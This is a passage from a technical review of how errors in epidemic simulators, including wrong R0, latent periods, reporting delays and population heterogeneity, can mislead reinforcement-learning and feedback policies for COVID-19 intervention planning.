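Köhler, Schwenkel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and optimal predictive control of the COVID-19 outbreak*, found with German data that a constant share can also mislead if people who test positive isolate. Their model separates detected from undetected infections and has eight states and 13 parameters. They had less than eight weeks of records to fit, so they restricted many parameters to ranges from other studies, including an R0 between 2.5 and 3.5. Many fitted values were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the assumed ranges strongly influenced the fit.

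Köhler and colleagues then varied the range allowed for the long-run share of infections that testing confirms. Their original fit allowed 30 to 45 per cent. Raising the upper limit to 60 per cent gave a second set of parameters, and lowering it to 40 per cent gave a third. Both new sets also matched the German records accurately, but the set with more detection implied a higher reproduction number under the same restrictions. Detected people infect few others in this model, so if testing finds more of the infections, the undetected people must each infect more to explain the same number of confirmed cases.

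A good fit to early case counts is weak evidence that a simulator has the right transmission rate. A reviewer should ask for the fits that assumed a different share of infections was reported, and for the R0 in each.

### What a mistimed intervention costs

A fixed plan also acts late if R0 is underestimated. In the opening example, a plan that imposes no restrictions until day 40 acts 13 days late.

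Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) calculated how much harm a shorter delay would do in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*. They used the SIR model, which leaves out the exposed and dead states, with an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days. The government in this model can restrict contact only once, for 28 days, and wants the lowest possible peak in infections. They proved that the best plan first holds Rt at 1, so that infections stay level while the number of susceptible people falls, and then stops all transmission for the remaining days.

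With perfect timing, this plan cuts the peak from about 30 per cent of the population infected at once to under 15 per cent. A measure of constant strictness does nearly as well, and 28 days of complete suppression brings the peak to well under 20 per cent. But if the government starts one week late, the peak is barely lower than with no intervention at all, especially under complete suppression. Starting a week early also loses much of the benefit because a second wave follows, though it is smaller and comes later.

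The plan is fragile because it deliberately lets the epidemic run before acting, and the best starting date falls while infections are still rising steeply. At the model's initial growth rate, infections multiply by 2.7 in a week. A late start can't be corrected because the highest peak has arrived by the time the measure begins, whereas a government that started early still has time to prepare for the second wave. Morris and colleagues found that timing matters less if a weak measure cuts transmission by 25 per cent throughout the epidemic. This measure lowers the initial weekly growth from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

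These figures assume that the government can impose restrictions only once. A policy that can bring restrictions back would lose less by starting early. In other respects the model is optimistic, because it assumes that the government knows R0 and the current number of infections exactly and errs only in timing. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* likewise reports that the best settings for such measures are often highly sensitive to the model's parameters. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for this kind of finely timed optimum, and training in a simulator with one fixed R0 never penalises it for leaving little margin for error.

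### When feedback corrects the error

*A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* points out that a fixed plan gives no guidance once the epidemic departs from its predicted course. A feedback policy can respond when cases exceed the forecast.

The agent in the opening example may still respond wrongly. When cases rise, it chooses the 60 per cent cut, because that stopped the growth in every epidemic it trained on. Very high case numbers may push it to something stricter, but its training never required it to respond to that cut failing. Morris and colleagues found a similar weakness. When their two-phase plan started at the wrong time, a version that tracked the actual number of susceptible people did slightly worse than one that followed the predicted numbers. The tracking version held infections steady, as intended, but at the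 wrong level.

Köhler and colleagues compared a fixed plan with a feedback policy under the same error in R0. The fixed plan was the best two-year schedule for the original parameters. The feedback policy used model predictive control, recalculating that schedule every week from the current state of the epidemic. It kept the original, wrong parameters, but it could raise its budget for restrictions when it forecast that intensive care would nearly fill up, and lower the budget when it forecast few patients.

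In the German model with the higher reproduction number, deaths rose significantly under the fixed plan, and feedback kept them much lower. Part of that reduction came from using more restriction in total. When Köhler and colleagues gave a new fixed plan the same total restriction in hindsight, it had about as many deaths as feedback after two years but left a very large number of people severely ill at the end. In the model with the lower reproduction number, feedback had almost the same outcome as the original fixed plan, with a lower social and economic burden. Feedback therefore helped with both errors, largely by changing how much restriction the country used.

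In that comparison, the feedback policy had perfect data. In a harder test, Köhler and colleagues made it underestimate the number of infections, in the model with the higher reproduction number. The policy took 140 days to detect that the epidemic was worse than expected, then tightened restrictions sharply. A cautious version, which planned for the worst case within stated error limits, was stricter from the start and had half as many deaths. Over two years, the total restrictions under the two versions differed by the equivalent of less than one week of lockdown.

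Delay causes the same problem even when the counts are accurate. Arango and Pelov tested a simple rule that locks down when intensive-care use passes 70 per cent of capacity and reopens when it falls back. In their model, the number of patients keeps rising for at least 11 days after a lockdown begins. A slightly higher transmission rate can therefore make a nearly safe threshold dangerous. Use peaked at 105 per cent of capacity when the reproduction number outside lockdown was 1.3, at 142 per cent when it was 1.5, and at 176 per cent when it was 1.7.

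Casella derives a limit for policies that try to steer an epidemic along a planned course while Rt is above 1. Such a policy has a reasonable safety margin only if the total delay between a change in infections and the response is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. In the four countries he studied, the delay was 9 to 12 days, and infections were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days before lockdown. With delays that long, steering is feasible only while Rt is below about 1.1, and halving the delays would raise that limit to just 1.2. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also finds that feedback becomes unstable when the delay is too long compared with the infectious period. Casella's limit applies to a standard class of controllers, and he notes that no theorem extends it to every possible policy.

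Suppression avoids the limit because infections start to fall once a measure brings Rt below 1, even if the authorities cannot see it yet. The delay then determines how bad the outbreak gets before the reports improve. In Casella's model of Italy, active cases peaked at eight times the number reported on the day of the lockdown, and in France they peaked at ten times. A government that locks down only when its hospitals are half full is therefore acting far too late.

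Di Lauro, Kiss and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve*, report a more favourable result. They tested a feedback rule on a simulated network of 16,000 people, modelled on the Italian town of Codogno, with average data delays of 3, 7 and 20 days. The rule reduced average deaths by 32 per cent in the worst case and 63 per cent in the best, compared with doing nothing. But results varied more between runs as the delay grew, and Di Lauro and colleagues warn that the rule becomes unreliable for any individual outbreak. The rule also always had a measure available that was strong enough to bring Rt below 1, because R0 was about 3 and the strictest level removed 75 per cent of transmission, leaving Rt at about 0.75.

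Feedback can therefore correct for a wrong R0 if one of the policy's actions brings the real Rt clearly below 1 and the policy switches to that action early. How long it can wait depends on the restrictions already in force. In the opening example, infections grow 1.6-fold during a ten-day delay under the inadequate 60 per cent cut, and a hospital system with some spare beds can absorb that increase. With no restrictions, infections grow ninefold over the same ten days.

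### The break-even R0

Every action has a value of R0 above which it no longer shrinks the epidemic. If the action removes a share c of transmission and nearly everyone is still susceptible, then:

break-even R0 = 1/(1 − c)

| Transmission removed | Break-even R0 | Rt if R0 is 2 | Rt if R0 is 3 | Rt if R0 is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
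| 70% | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The check compares this number with the plausible range of R0, which needs a source. For Covid-19, Morris and colleagues cite estimates from 2 to 3.5. Casella's fits for the four countries gave 3.6 to 4.0, all above that range. He tuned them by hand, though, and such figures depend on the assumed latent and infectious periods. A reviewer in 2020 could reasonably have used 2 to 4. The 60 per cent cut stops working at 2.5, so it fails across most of that range.

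The value of c is also uncertain, often more so than R0. Casella cites an analysis of 11 European countries in which lockdown reduced the reproduction number by 50 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 80 per cent. That interval puts the break-even R0 between 1.1 and 5. In his own fit for the United Kingdom, the margin was small. Restrictions had removed 73 per cent of transmission by the time of the full lockdown, which gives a break-even value of 3.7, and R0 was 3.6. Rt was therefore 0.97, and daily cases levelled off instead of falling as they did in Italy.

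A policy that operates this close to its break-even point is a poor choice even if the central estimate is right. Song, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic policy assessment by artificial intelligence*, trained agents to restrict travel in a simulation built on mobility data from Beijing. Under a city-wide lockdown policy, each extra percentage point of normal travel that the agents allowed added 27 infections, up to 42 per cent. Beyond that, each extra point added 3,697. The benefit of allowing slightly more travel is small compared with the harm of passing that threshold.

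The check should cover both the action the policy usually chooses and the strictest one available. If the strictest action fails at the top of the range, no trained policy can shrink an outbreak there before immunity builds up. If the strictest action passes but the policy's usual action fails, controlling the outbreak depends on whether the policy escalates, which the agent in the opening example had no reason to learn to do. At the bottom of the range, the same formula gives the smallest cut in transmission that would be enough, which is just over 50 per cent for an R0 of 2. Any stricter cut guards against a higher R0.

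Arango and Pelov suggest repeating the comparison once a policy is in use. If the measured reproduction number differs from the calculated average, they attribute the difference to the open periods, recalculate the open value and retrain. For example, if a cycle of five days open and four closed should average 1.03 but the measured figure is 1.26, their formula raises the open value from 1.3 to 1.7. But the measurement would be the same if the open value were still 1.3 and lockdown reduced the reproduction number only to 1.2 instead of 0.7. In that case the retrained policy would lock down for six days in every nine, the average would still be 1.23, and the epidemic would keep growing. Measuring the open and closed periods separately would show which value was wrong, but the reporting delay is longer than either period, so the authorities may have to hold one setting for several weeks to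 measure it.

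## Checking disease timing and reporting delays

Health authorities can measure how fast an outbreak is growing, but calculating R0 from that growth rate also requires the average latent and infectious periods. A simulator with the wrong periods can match the early case curve exactly and still mispredict which measures would stop the outbreak.

Suppose infections grow at 0.1 per day, doubling every seven days, and people are infectious for five days on average. In the SEIR equations, a latent period of three days then gives an R0 of (1 + 0.1 × 3) × (1 + 0.1 × 5), or 1.95. A latent period of six days gives 2.4, because with more time between generations of cases, each case must infect more people to keep up the same growth. The two outbreaks produce the same curve until someone intervenes.

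If the government now halves transmission, Rt falls to 0.975 in the outbreak with the three-day latent period, and infections drop by about 17 per cent over 60 days. In the outbreak with the six-day latent period, Rt falls only to 1.2, and infections nearly triple in that time. An agent trained with a three-day latent period would learn that halving transmission is enough to contain the disease, and would rely on this in the six-day outbreak, where infections would keep growing.

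Modellers may not be able to detect the wrong latent period from the curve after the measure. With the six-day latent period, infections keep growing at 0.017 per day. A simulator with a three-day latent period can reproduce that growth if its measure removes 41 per cent of transmission instead of 50. A modeller who refits the simulator could conclude that people are ignoring the rules, when the error is in the latent period.

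Some measures avoid this problem. Suppose mass testing finds and isolates infected people at a rate of 0.1 per day from the moment of infection. Growth stops in both outbreaks, because isolation removes people as fast as infections multiply. This works only if the tests detect people who are not yet infectious. Many other measures, such as closing schools or limiting gatherings, cut contacts instead, so the problem remains for them.

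### How much the periods vary

R0 also depends on how much the periods differ from person to person. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, give a general rule that uses the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the moment they infect someone else:

1/R = the average of e^(−r × generation interval)

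The exponential term accounts for growth. In an epidemic growing at rate r, the number of new infections a days ago was e^(−ra) times today's number, so fewer people are now a days into their infection and able to pass it on.

If everyone has a latent period of exactly three days and is infectious for exactly five, all transmission happens between days 3 and 8 after infection. A growth rate of 0.1 per day then implies an R0 of 1.72, instead of the 1.95 implied by the exponential model. Halving transmission lowers Rt to 0.86, so the outbreak shrinks much faster than the exponential model predicts.

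This difference arises because fixing the latent period raises its factor in the R0 formula from 1.3 to 1.35, while fixing the infectious period lowers its factor from 1.5 to 1.27. In the exponential version, a few very long infections cause mostly late transmission, which adds little to early growth. The average generation interval is eight days with exponential periods and 5.5 days with fixed ones, even though the average latent and infectious periods are the same.

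Most real diseases fall between these extremes, and sub-states can represent them. If the latent period has m sub-states and an average length of L days, and the infectious period has n sub-states and an average length of D days, then:

R0 = rD × (1 + rL/m)^m / (1 − (1 + rD/n)^(−n))

With one sub-state for each period, this is the usual SEIR formula. As the number of sub-states grows, it approaches the result for periods of fixed length. Wearing and colleagues use this relationship, but their article misprinted it. *Correction* (Wearing, Rohani and Keeling, 2005) gives the right version, which anyone copying the equation into code should use.

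| Average latent period | Waiting times | R0 if r is 0.1 | Rt after halving transmission | Cut needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential | 1.50 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 3 days | Exponential | 1.95 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 3 days | Two sub-states each | 1.84 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 3 days | Fixed | 1.72 | 0.86 | 42% |
| 6 days | Exponential | 2.40 | 1.20 | 58% |
| 6 days | Two sub-states each | 2.35 | 1.17 | 57% |
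| 6 days | Fixed | 2.32 | 1.16 | 57% |

In this example, the length of the latent period matters more than the shape of its distribution, and leaving the period out causes the largest error. In a simulator without an exposed state, a 33 per cent cut would appear to be enough, when the cut needed could be 58 per cent.

The exponential assumption can make R0 too high or too low. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day and an infectious period of five days, it overstates R0 if the latent period is shorter than about seven days and understates it if the latent period is longer. With a three-day latent period, the two versions agree at a growth rate of about 0.3 per day, and the exponential version gives the lower R0 when growth is faster.

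Wearing and colleagues claim in their abstract that assuming exponentially distributed latent and infectious periods always leads to an underestimate of R0, but their results show that this holds only for fast-growing outbreaks. In their main example, the latent and infectious periods average one week each and infections double every two and a half days. The formula gives an R0 of 8.5 if the periods are exponentially distributed and 15.3 if they are fixed.

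Data from real outbreaks show both small and large effects. Wallinga and Lipsitch applied several models to the 1918 influenza pandemic, using the median early growth rate in 45 American cities, 0.20 per day, and generation intervals averaging 2.85 days from a later study of Japanese households. The reproduction number was 1.57 in a model without a latent period, 1.65 in the SEIR model, and 1.73 when they used the observed distribution of intervals. A measure that removed 40 per cent of transmission would have brought the first two estimates below 1 but left the third slightly above it.

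Wearing and colleagues found a far larger gap in an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. A model without a latent period fitted the daily cases with an R0 of 3.74. A model with a latent period and two sub-states for each stage produced a similar-looking curve with an R0 of 35.9. Controlling the outbreak would require cutting transmission by 73 per cent under the first model and 97 per cent under the second. The small population accounts for part of this difference, and the higher estimate changed considerably with the number of days in the fit, so 35.9 is not a reliable value for influenza. But the case curve alone was not enough to determine which model was right.

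Better timing data have to come from tracing who infected whom, but these data are also biased. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* distinguishes between the intervals expected from the disease itself and those realised during an outbreak. While infections are rising, many infectious people caught the disease only recently, so tracing back from new cases finds too many short intervals. A modeller who uses these intervals without correcting them will underestimate R0.

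### Spread before symptoms

If the latent period is three days and the incubation period is five, people spread the disease for two days before symptoms give them a reason to stay at home.

An SEIRD simulator has no separate state for people who are infectious but have no symptoms or are otherwise undetectable. If the modeller lets the agent isolate people as soon as they become infectious, perfect isolation stops all transmission in the simulator, and the agent learns that isolating the sick can replace a lockdown. Wearing and colleagues avoided this by adding the missing state, which lasted two days in their example, and allowing isolation only after it.

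The table below applies the same idea to the outbreak with a three-day latent period and a growth rate of 0.1 per day. It assumes everyone eventually develops symptoms and then isolates completely.

| Days infectious before isolation | Rt with exponential waiting times | Rt with fixed waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
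| 5 | 1.23 | 1.72 |

With a three-day delay, isolation controls the outbreak in the exponential simulator but not in the fixed-period one. The exponential simulator starts with the higher R0, but late isolation still cuts short its few very long infections. If everyone is infectious for five days, isolation on day 5 prevents no transmission. Including people who never develop symptoms would raise every figure in the table.

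Contact tracing is easier when the latent period is long, because tracers have more time to quarantine contacts before they become infectious. Suppose someone isolates after three infectious days and names a person they infected on the first of those days. With a three-day latent period, that contact is already becoming infectious, whereas a six-day period gives tracers three more days to find them. A simulator with too short a latent period can therefore overrate general restrictions and underrate contact tracing, leading an agent that chooses between them to pick the wrong one.

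### What an agent can observe

Mai and colleagues trained their agents on exact compartment counts, but in a real outbreak such agents would receive counts that are late, incomplete and noisy.

Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, describe the basic distortion with one equation:

reported cases today = share reported × e^(−r × delay) × infections today

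If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day and are reported ten days late, today's infections are 2.7 times today's reported cases, even if every infection is eventually reported. If only 30 per cent are ever reported, they are nine times today's reported cases.

Suppose an agent has learned to lock down when new infections reach 1,000 a day. If it were given reported cases instead, it would lock down 22 days late. Ten of those days come from the delay, and the other 12 from under-reporting, because infections must grow further before the reported count reaches 1,000. When infections are falling at the same rate, the two errors partly cancel, because under-reporting makes the count too low and the delay makes it too high. The agent would then reopen two days too early.

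Parag and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with random delays and reporting. On average, the lag in reported cases was more than six times as long when cases rose past a threshold as when they fell below it. Estimates of R also degraded more during growth. Most infections in a growing epidemic are recent, and recent infections have not yet been reported. An agent that performs well on reported data while an outbreak declines may therefore respond far too late to the next wave.

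An agent can't correct for the delay using a single case count, because the number of current infections also depends on the trend. With complete reporting and a ten-day delay, 100 new cases reported today imply about 270 new infections today if the epidemic is growing at 0.1 per day, but about 37 if it is shrinking at that rate. The agent needs recent counts to estimate the trend, and a record of its own recent actions, because their effects don't yet show in the reports.

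### Control with noisy surveillance data

Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, tested how much these distortions harm a feedback policy. The policy, like Köhler and colleagues', uses model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. Every week or two, the algorithm estimates R from recent cases, simulates the next 12 to 14 days under each available measure, and picks the measure with the best expected score.

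The three options are no restrictions, social distancing that halves transmission, and a lockdown that removes 80 per cent of it. The algorithm aims to hold infections near a target, which is 5,000 a day in the main Covid-19 example. It is penalised for missing the target, again for exceeding it by more than half, and for each day of restrictions. Beregi and Parag ran it on two simulated diseases, one like Covid-19 (an R0 of 3.5 and an average generation interval of 6.5 days) and one like Ebola (2.5 and 15 days). They compared it with a rule that locks down above one case threshold and reopens below another, and with a fixed cycle of 45 days locked down and nine days open.

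With perfect data, the algorithm kept Covid-19 infections close to the target. When reports arrived an average of seven days late, infections peaked higher and swung more widely but stayed at a manageable level. The algorithm used each measure for about the same share of days in both cases, so the worse results came from imposing and lifting measures at the wrong times.

Longer delays did much more harm. When the average delay was 21 days and varied little between cases, infections peaked at 100 to 1,000 times the target for Covid-19 and four to five times the target for Ebola. The diseases' growth rates explain most of this difference. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for calculating the growth rate from the kind of generation intervals that Beregi and Parag used. With their parameters, the growth rate without restrictions is 0.24 per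 day for Covid-19 and 0.065 for Ebola. Over 21 days, infections would therefore grow about 150-fold for Covid-19 and fourfold for Ebola. A policy that works for Ebola despite a three-week delay may therefore be useless for Covid-19.

The fixed cycle does not use the data, so delays did not affect it. When most reports took about equally long, it limited Covid-19 peaks better than feedback once the average delay passed about 10.5 to 14 days. When some reports arrived quickly and others very late, feedback remained worthwhile at every average delay tested, because the quick reports gave the algorithm some recent information. But the cycle cost more than the algorithm, and Beregi and Parag had tuned it to the correct R0 and the correct effect of lockdown, which a government with poor data would probably not know.

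They also combined an average delay of 10.5 days with reporting of roughly a quarter to a third of infections, both based on French and Italian estimates for Covid-19.

| Disease | Peak relative to target, weekly review | Peak relative to target, review every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | About 5 times | About 10 times |
| Ebola | About 3 times | About 4 times |

Reviewing policy only every two weeks has much the same effect as a longer reporting delay. An agent trained to act every day may therefore do worse when the government meets every two weeks, even if the data are the same.

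Parag and colleagues used the same algorithm to find which decisions noisy data affects most. For Covid-19, noisy data delayed the start of a lockdown by two to four weeks but its end by less than one week. For Ebola, it delayed the start by four to five weeks and the end by one to two weeks. They conclude that governments may need to act on weaker evidence when infections are rising than when they are falling. A builder can give an agent the same tendency by training it on delayed reports, so that waiting for clearer data leads to worse outcomes during training.

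These tests favour feedback because the algorithm made its forecasts with the same model that generated the epidemics, so it knew the generation intervals exactly and, in most runs, the effect of each measure. But they are also harsh, because the algorithm did not correct for delay or under-reporting. A learned policy could do better if it trained on realistic reports, or worse if it trained on true infection counts and had no way to re-estimate R.

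### An agent limited to tests and hospital counts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) trained an early agent that chose restrictions without access to the true number of infections. They used an agent-based simulator of a town of 1,000 people, where residents moved hourly between homes, workplaces, schools and shops. Each day the agent received the number of people in hospital and summaries of test results, which included false positives and false negatives. It could then tighten or loosen restrictions by one step on a five-stage scale, or leave them unchanged.

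The training method, soft actor-critic, uses one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate how good they are (the critic). Kompella and colleagues gave the true infection numbers to the critic but not to the actor. A simulator can supply these numbers during training, and they can make the critic's estimates more accurate. The finished policy uses only the actor, so it doesn't need the true numbers, which would be unavailable in a real outbreak.

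When Kompella and colleagues simulated an epidemic without restrictions, tests and hospital admissions made it appear smaller and later than it was. Their agent still learned to keep critical cases within hospital capacity at a lower economic cost than the best hand-written rule. That rule imposed the strictest stage for 30 days once ten people were infected, then reopened in ten-day steps. Across 30 simulated outbreaks, the learned policy did better on every measure they reported. It also worked well when it could act only every three days, and slightly less well when it could act only weekly.

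This result shows that an agent can learn a useful policy from imperfect observations. It doesn't show how much worse the imperfect observations made the policy, because Kompella and colleagues did not report a comparison with an agent that observed the true numbers. They also tested the policy in the simulator it was trained in, with the same testing system, where an agent can learn how reports relate to infections under one particular delay. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, a policy that has learned to allow for a five-day delay in effect multiplies reported cases by 1.6. If the real delay is ten days, it should multiply them by 2.7.

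### Running the checks

To check the disease timing, a reviewer changes the latent and infectious periods and refits the transmission rate each time, so that every version of the simulator grows as fast as the real outbreak:

1. Estimate the growth rate from case data, with a range that allows for noise and changes in testing.
2. Choose several plausible latent and infectious periods, and give each version one, two or many sub-states.
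3. Calculate R0 for each version from the formula above, and divide it by the average infectious period to get β.
4. Run the policy in each version and note whether its usual action and its strictest action bring Rt below 1.

Skipping the refit can reverse the conclusion. In the outbreak with a three-day latent period, β is 0.39. If the latent period is raised to six days, β must rise to 0.48 to match the real outbreak's growth of 0.1 per day, and halving transmission no longer stops the outbreak from growing. If β is left at 0.39, simulated growth slows to 0.07 per day, so the longer latent period seems to make the disease easier to control.

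If the policy succeeds in every version, its success doesn't depend on the exact timing within the range tested. The formula assumes that everyone mixes equally. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the link between R and the growth rate also depends on contact patterns when a population has different groups, so a simulator with age groups or districts has to be refitted separately.

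To measure the effect of imperfect data, the reviewer keeps the simulated disease unchanged and replaces the true states with simulated reports. Beregi and Parag's method, which is easy to copy, draws a random delay for the infections and then reports a random share of the delayed cases. The policy should receive only what would have arrived by that day, and the delay should include incubation periods, laboratory times and the government's own review schedule. The reviewer then measures how far performance drops compared with using the true states.

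The reviewer can then lengthen the delay until a simple fixed plan does better than the policy. If that happens at 12 days and the real delay is 10, the policy has little margin. The test should include delays that vary widely between cases and delays that hardly vary, since Beregi and Parag got very different results from the two when the average delay was the same.

It should also include delays that change during an outbreak, which their main tests left out. Laboratories can fall behind as cases rise. If each day's infections take half a day longer to report than the previous day's, an epidemic growing at 0.1 per day appears to grow at only 0.067 per day. A policy that passed with a constant delay could then relax its measures because slower reporting made the outbreak seem to be slowing.

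## Checking population structure and behaviour

A simulator can match an outbreak's R0, growth rate and timing and still lead an agent to choose the wrong control measure, because all three are averages over the population. A model that assumes equal mixing, such as Rao's SEIRD model, leaves out the differences between households, age groups and regions, and between people with many contacts and people with few.

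Household transmission alone can determine whether a lockdown works. If a quarter of transmission happens at home, a stay-at-home order that removes 80 per cent of transmission everywhere else removes only 60 per cent overall. With an R0 of 2.5, Rt falls to 1.0 and infections stay level. A simulator that applies the 80 per cent cut to all contacts gives an Rt of 0.5, so the agent is trained on outbreaks that the same order ends quickly.

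### Two groups with unequal contact

Suppose 20 per cent of a population have a contact rate of 3 and the other 80 per cent have a rate of 0.5, so the mean is 1. Mixing is proportionate, so people meet each group in proportion to the contacts that group makes. If a person with a contact rate of 1 would infect 1.25 others, a modeller who looks only at the mean will set R0 to 1.25.

The correct value is 2.5. The high-contact group makes 60 per cent of all contacts, so 60 per cent of early infections occur there, and each of those causes 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 more. The other 40 per cent cause 0.625 each. The average is 0.6 × 3.75 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 2.5. For any set of contact rates under proportionate mixing:

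R0 = value for the mean contact rate × (average of the squared rates)/(square of the average rate)

Fitting the simulator to the observed growth rate avoids this error, because the growth rate reflects the true R0. But the fitted simulator still treats everyone as the same average person.

| Who is immune | R in a one-group simulator fitted to an R0 of 2.5 | R in the two-group population |
|---|---|---|
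| Nobody | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A random 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The high-contact 20% | No such option | 0.25 |

With the high-contact group immune, each remaining case makes 0.625 infectious contacts, and only 40 per cent of those contacts are with people who can still catch the disease. An agent trained in the one-group simulator can't learn to vaccinate that group, however long it trains. It learns that vaccinating a fifth of the population leaves the epidemic growing, so it may choose a lockdown instead.

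The two-group population is a compartmental model with each health state split in two, and it can represent the control of superspreaders if the high-contact people share something that an authority can recognise, such as an occupation. Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues (2023) therefore overstate the problem when they argue in *Pyfectious* that compartmental models cannot represent such control, for which they built an individual-level simulator. Individual detail becomes necessary when a measure depends on a person's own history, as contact tracing does. One agent described in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* trained in an agent-based simulator and favoured vaccinating potential superspreaders early and quarantining people at high risk.

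### Where immunity builds up

People with many contacts tend to catch an infection early, so immunity builds up first where it blocks the most transmission. In the two-group population, R falls to 1 without restrictions once 26 per cent of people have had the disease (65 per cent of the high-contact group and 16 per cent of everyone else). With equal mixing and the same R0, R falls to 1 only once 60 per cent of people have had it.

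Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, made this calculation for Covid-19 with less extreme differences in contact. They divided the population into six age groups, using contact rates from a survey. Within each age group, half the people had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts, and a quarter had twice as many. The table shows the percentage of people who must have been infected before all restrictions can end without a second wave.

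| Population structure | R0 of 2.0 | R0 of 2.5 | R0 of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Age groups | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Activity levels | 37.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Both | 34.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

Activity matters more than age here, so a simulator with a detailed age structure can still miss most of the effect. At the 43 per cent threshold, 78 per cent of highly active teenagers have had the disease, compared with 15 per cent of the least active people over 60. Because infections are so uneven, a simulator that applies one death rate to all of them will miscalculate deaths from a disease that mainly kills the old.

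Britton and colleagues also simulated restrictions of different strengths that began on 15 March and ended on 30 June. Only the strictest led to a severe second wave, and more people were infected in total than under moderate restrictions, because the epidemic was further from finished when the restrictions ended. If an agent's training simulation ended on 30 June and its reward counted only infections, the agent would choose the strictest restrictions and never encounter the second wave. The simulation should therefore run well past the end of restrictions. Britton and colleagues note that lifting measures gradually can prevent the overshoot in infections.

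A policy trained with equal mixing will tend to wait for more immunity than it needs, which prolongs restrictions. Exaggerating the differences between people is more dangerous, because a policy that has learned to reopen at 43 per cent immunity would allow an epidemic with an Rt of 1.4 if the population mixed equally. Britton and colleagues call their activity levels arbitrary and offer 43 per cent as an illustration, not an estimate. They also assume that immunity lasts and that nobody's activity level changes. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) also finds lower thresholds when people differ in susceptibility or exposure, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

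Sweden's experience shows the risk of relying on such thresholds. According to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread*, the Swedish health authority predicted in late April 2020 that the country would approach herd immunity in May, using models that assumed a homogeneous population. This did not happen in May or June. Unequal activity can't explain the error, because including it in the models would have lowered the threshold and made the forecast even more optimistic.

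Uneven immunity can also make a useless measure look effective. When 10 per cent of the two-group population has had the disease, R has fallen from 2.5 to 1.85, but a one-group simulator predicts 2.25. A modeller who fits the one-group simulator to the data will attribute the difference, an 18 per cent cut in transmission, to whatever restriction was in force. An agent trained in the fitted simulator will then learn to use that restriction.

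### Superspreading and chance

Differences between individuals also make small outbreaks unpredictable. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) modelled each infected person as having their own expected number of onward infections, drawn at random. The number of people a case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and a dispersion parameter k. The smaller k is, the more transmission comes from a few people. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that this variation makes an introduced disease more likely to die out, but that the outbreaks that survive grow more explosively.

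For Covid-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1 if R0 is 2.5, with around 10 per cent of cases causing 80 per cent of transmission. The effect on small outbreaks follows from the distribution:

| How infections vary, with an R0 of 2.5 | Cases that infect nobody | Outbreaks from one case that die out | Outbreaks from ten cases that die out |
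|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equally infectious | 8% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| SEIRD model with chance events (k = 1) | 29% | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| Strong superspreading (k = 0.1) | 72% | 86% | 22% |

The ordinary SEIRD equations have no chance events, so an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 never dies out at the start. An agent trained on them learns that every imported case leads to an epidemic, and may lock down for outbreaks that would have ended on their own.

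Waiting to see whether an outbreak takes off is also risky. When k is 0.1, the outbreaks that survive have on average about seven times as many cases as the smooth equations predict. With a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five, that puts them roughly 13 days ahead of the predicted curve. A policy that learned from the predicted curve how long it could wait would therefore act late in the outbreaks that need a response.

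The average result over many simulations is a poor way to judge a policy on such a disease. Out of 100 simulations that each begin with one case, about 86 die out whatever the policy does, so doing nothing looks successful in most of them. A reviewer should compare policies on the outbreaks that take off, and report the worst results as well as the mean. Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Context matters* that, for livestock disease, the actions that work best on average over all possible epidemics need not be best for each one. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can still occur when R is slightly below 1 if infectiousness varies enough.

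*Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which estimates of k for Covid-19 ranged from 0.01 to 0.72. With an R0 of 2.5, an outbreak that starts from one case has a 98 per cent chance of dying out at the lowest of these values and a 47 per cent chance at the highest, so testing at a single value of k isn't adequate.

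The cause of superspreading matters as much as its extent. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes people who spread more because they meet more people from people who are biologically more infectious. People with more contacts also catch the disease sooner, so the epidemic slows as fewer of them remain to be infected. People who are biologically more infectious may be no more likely than anyone else to catch it.

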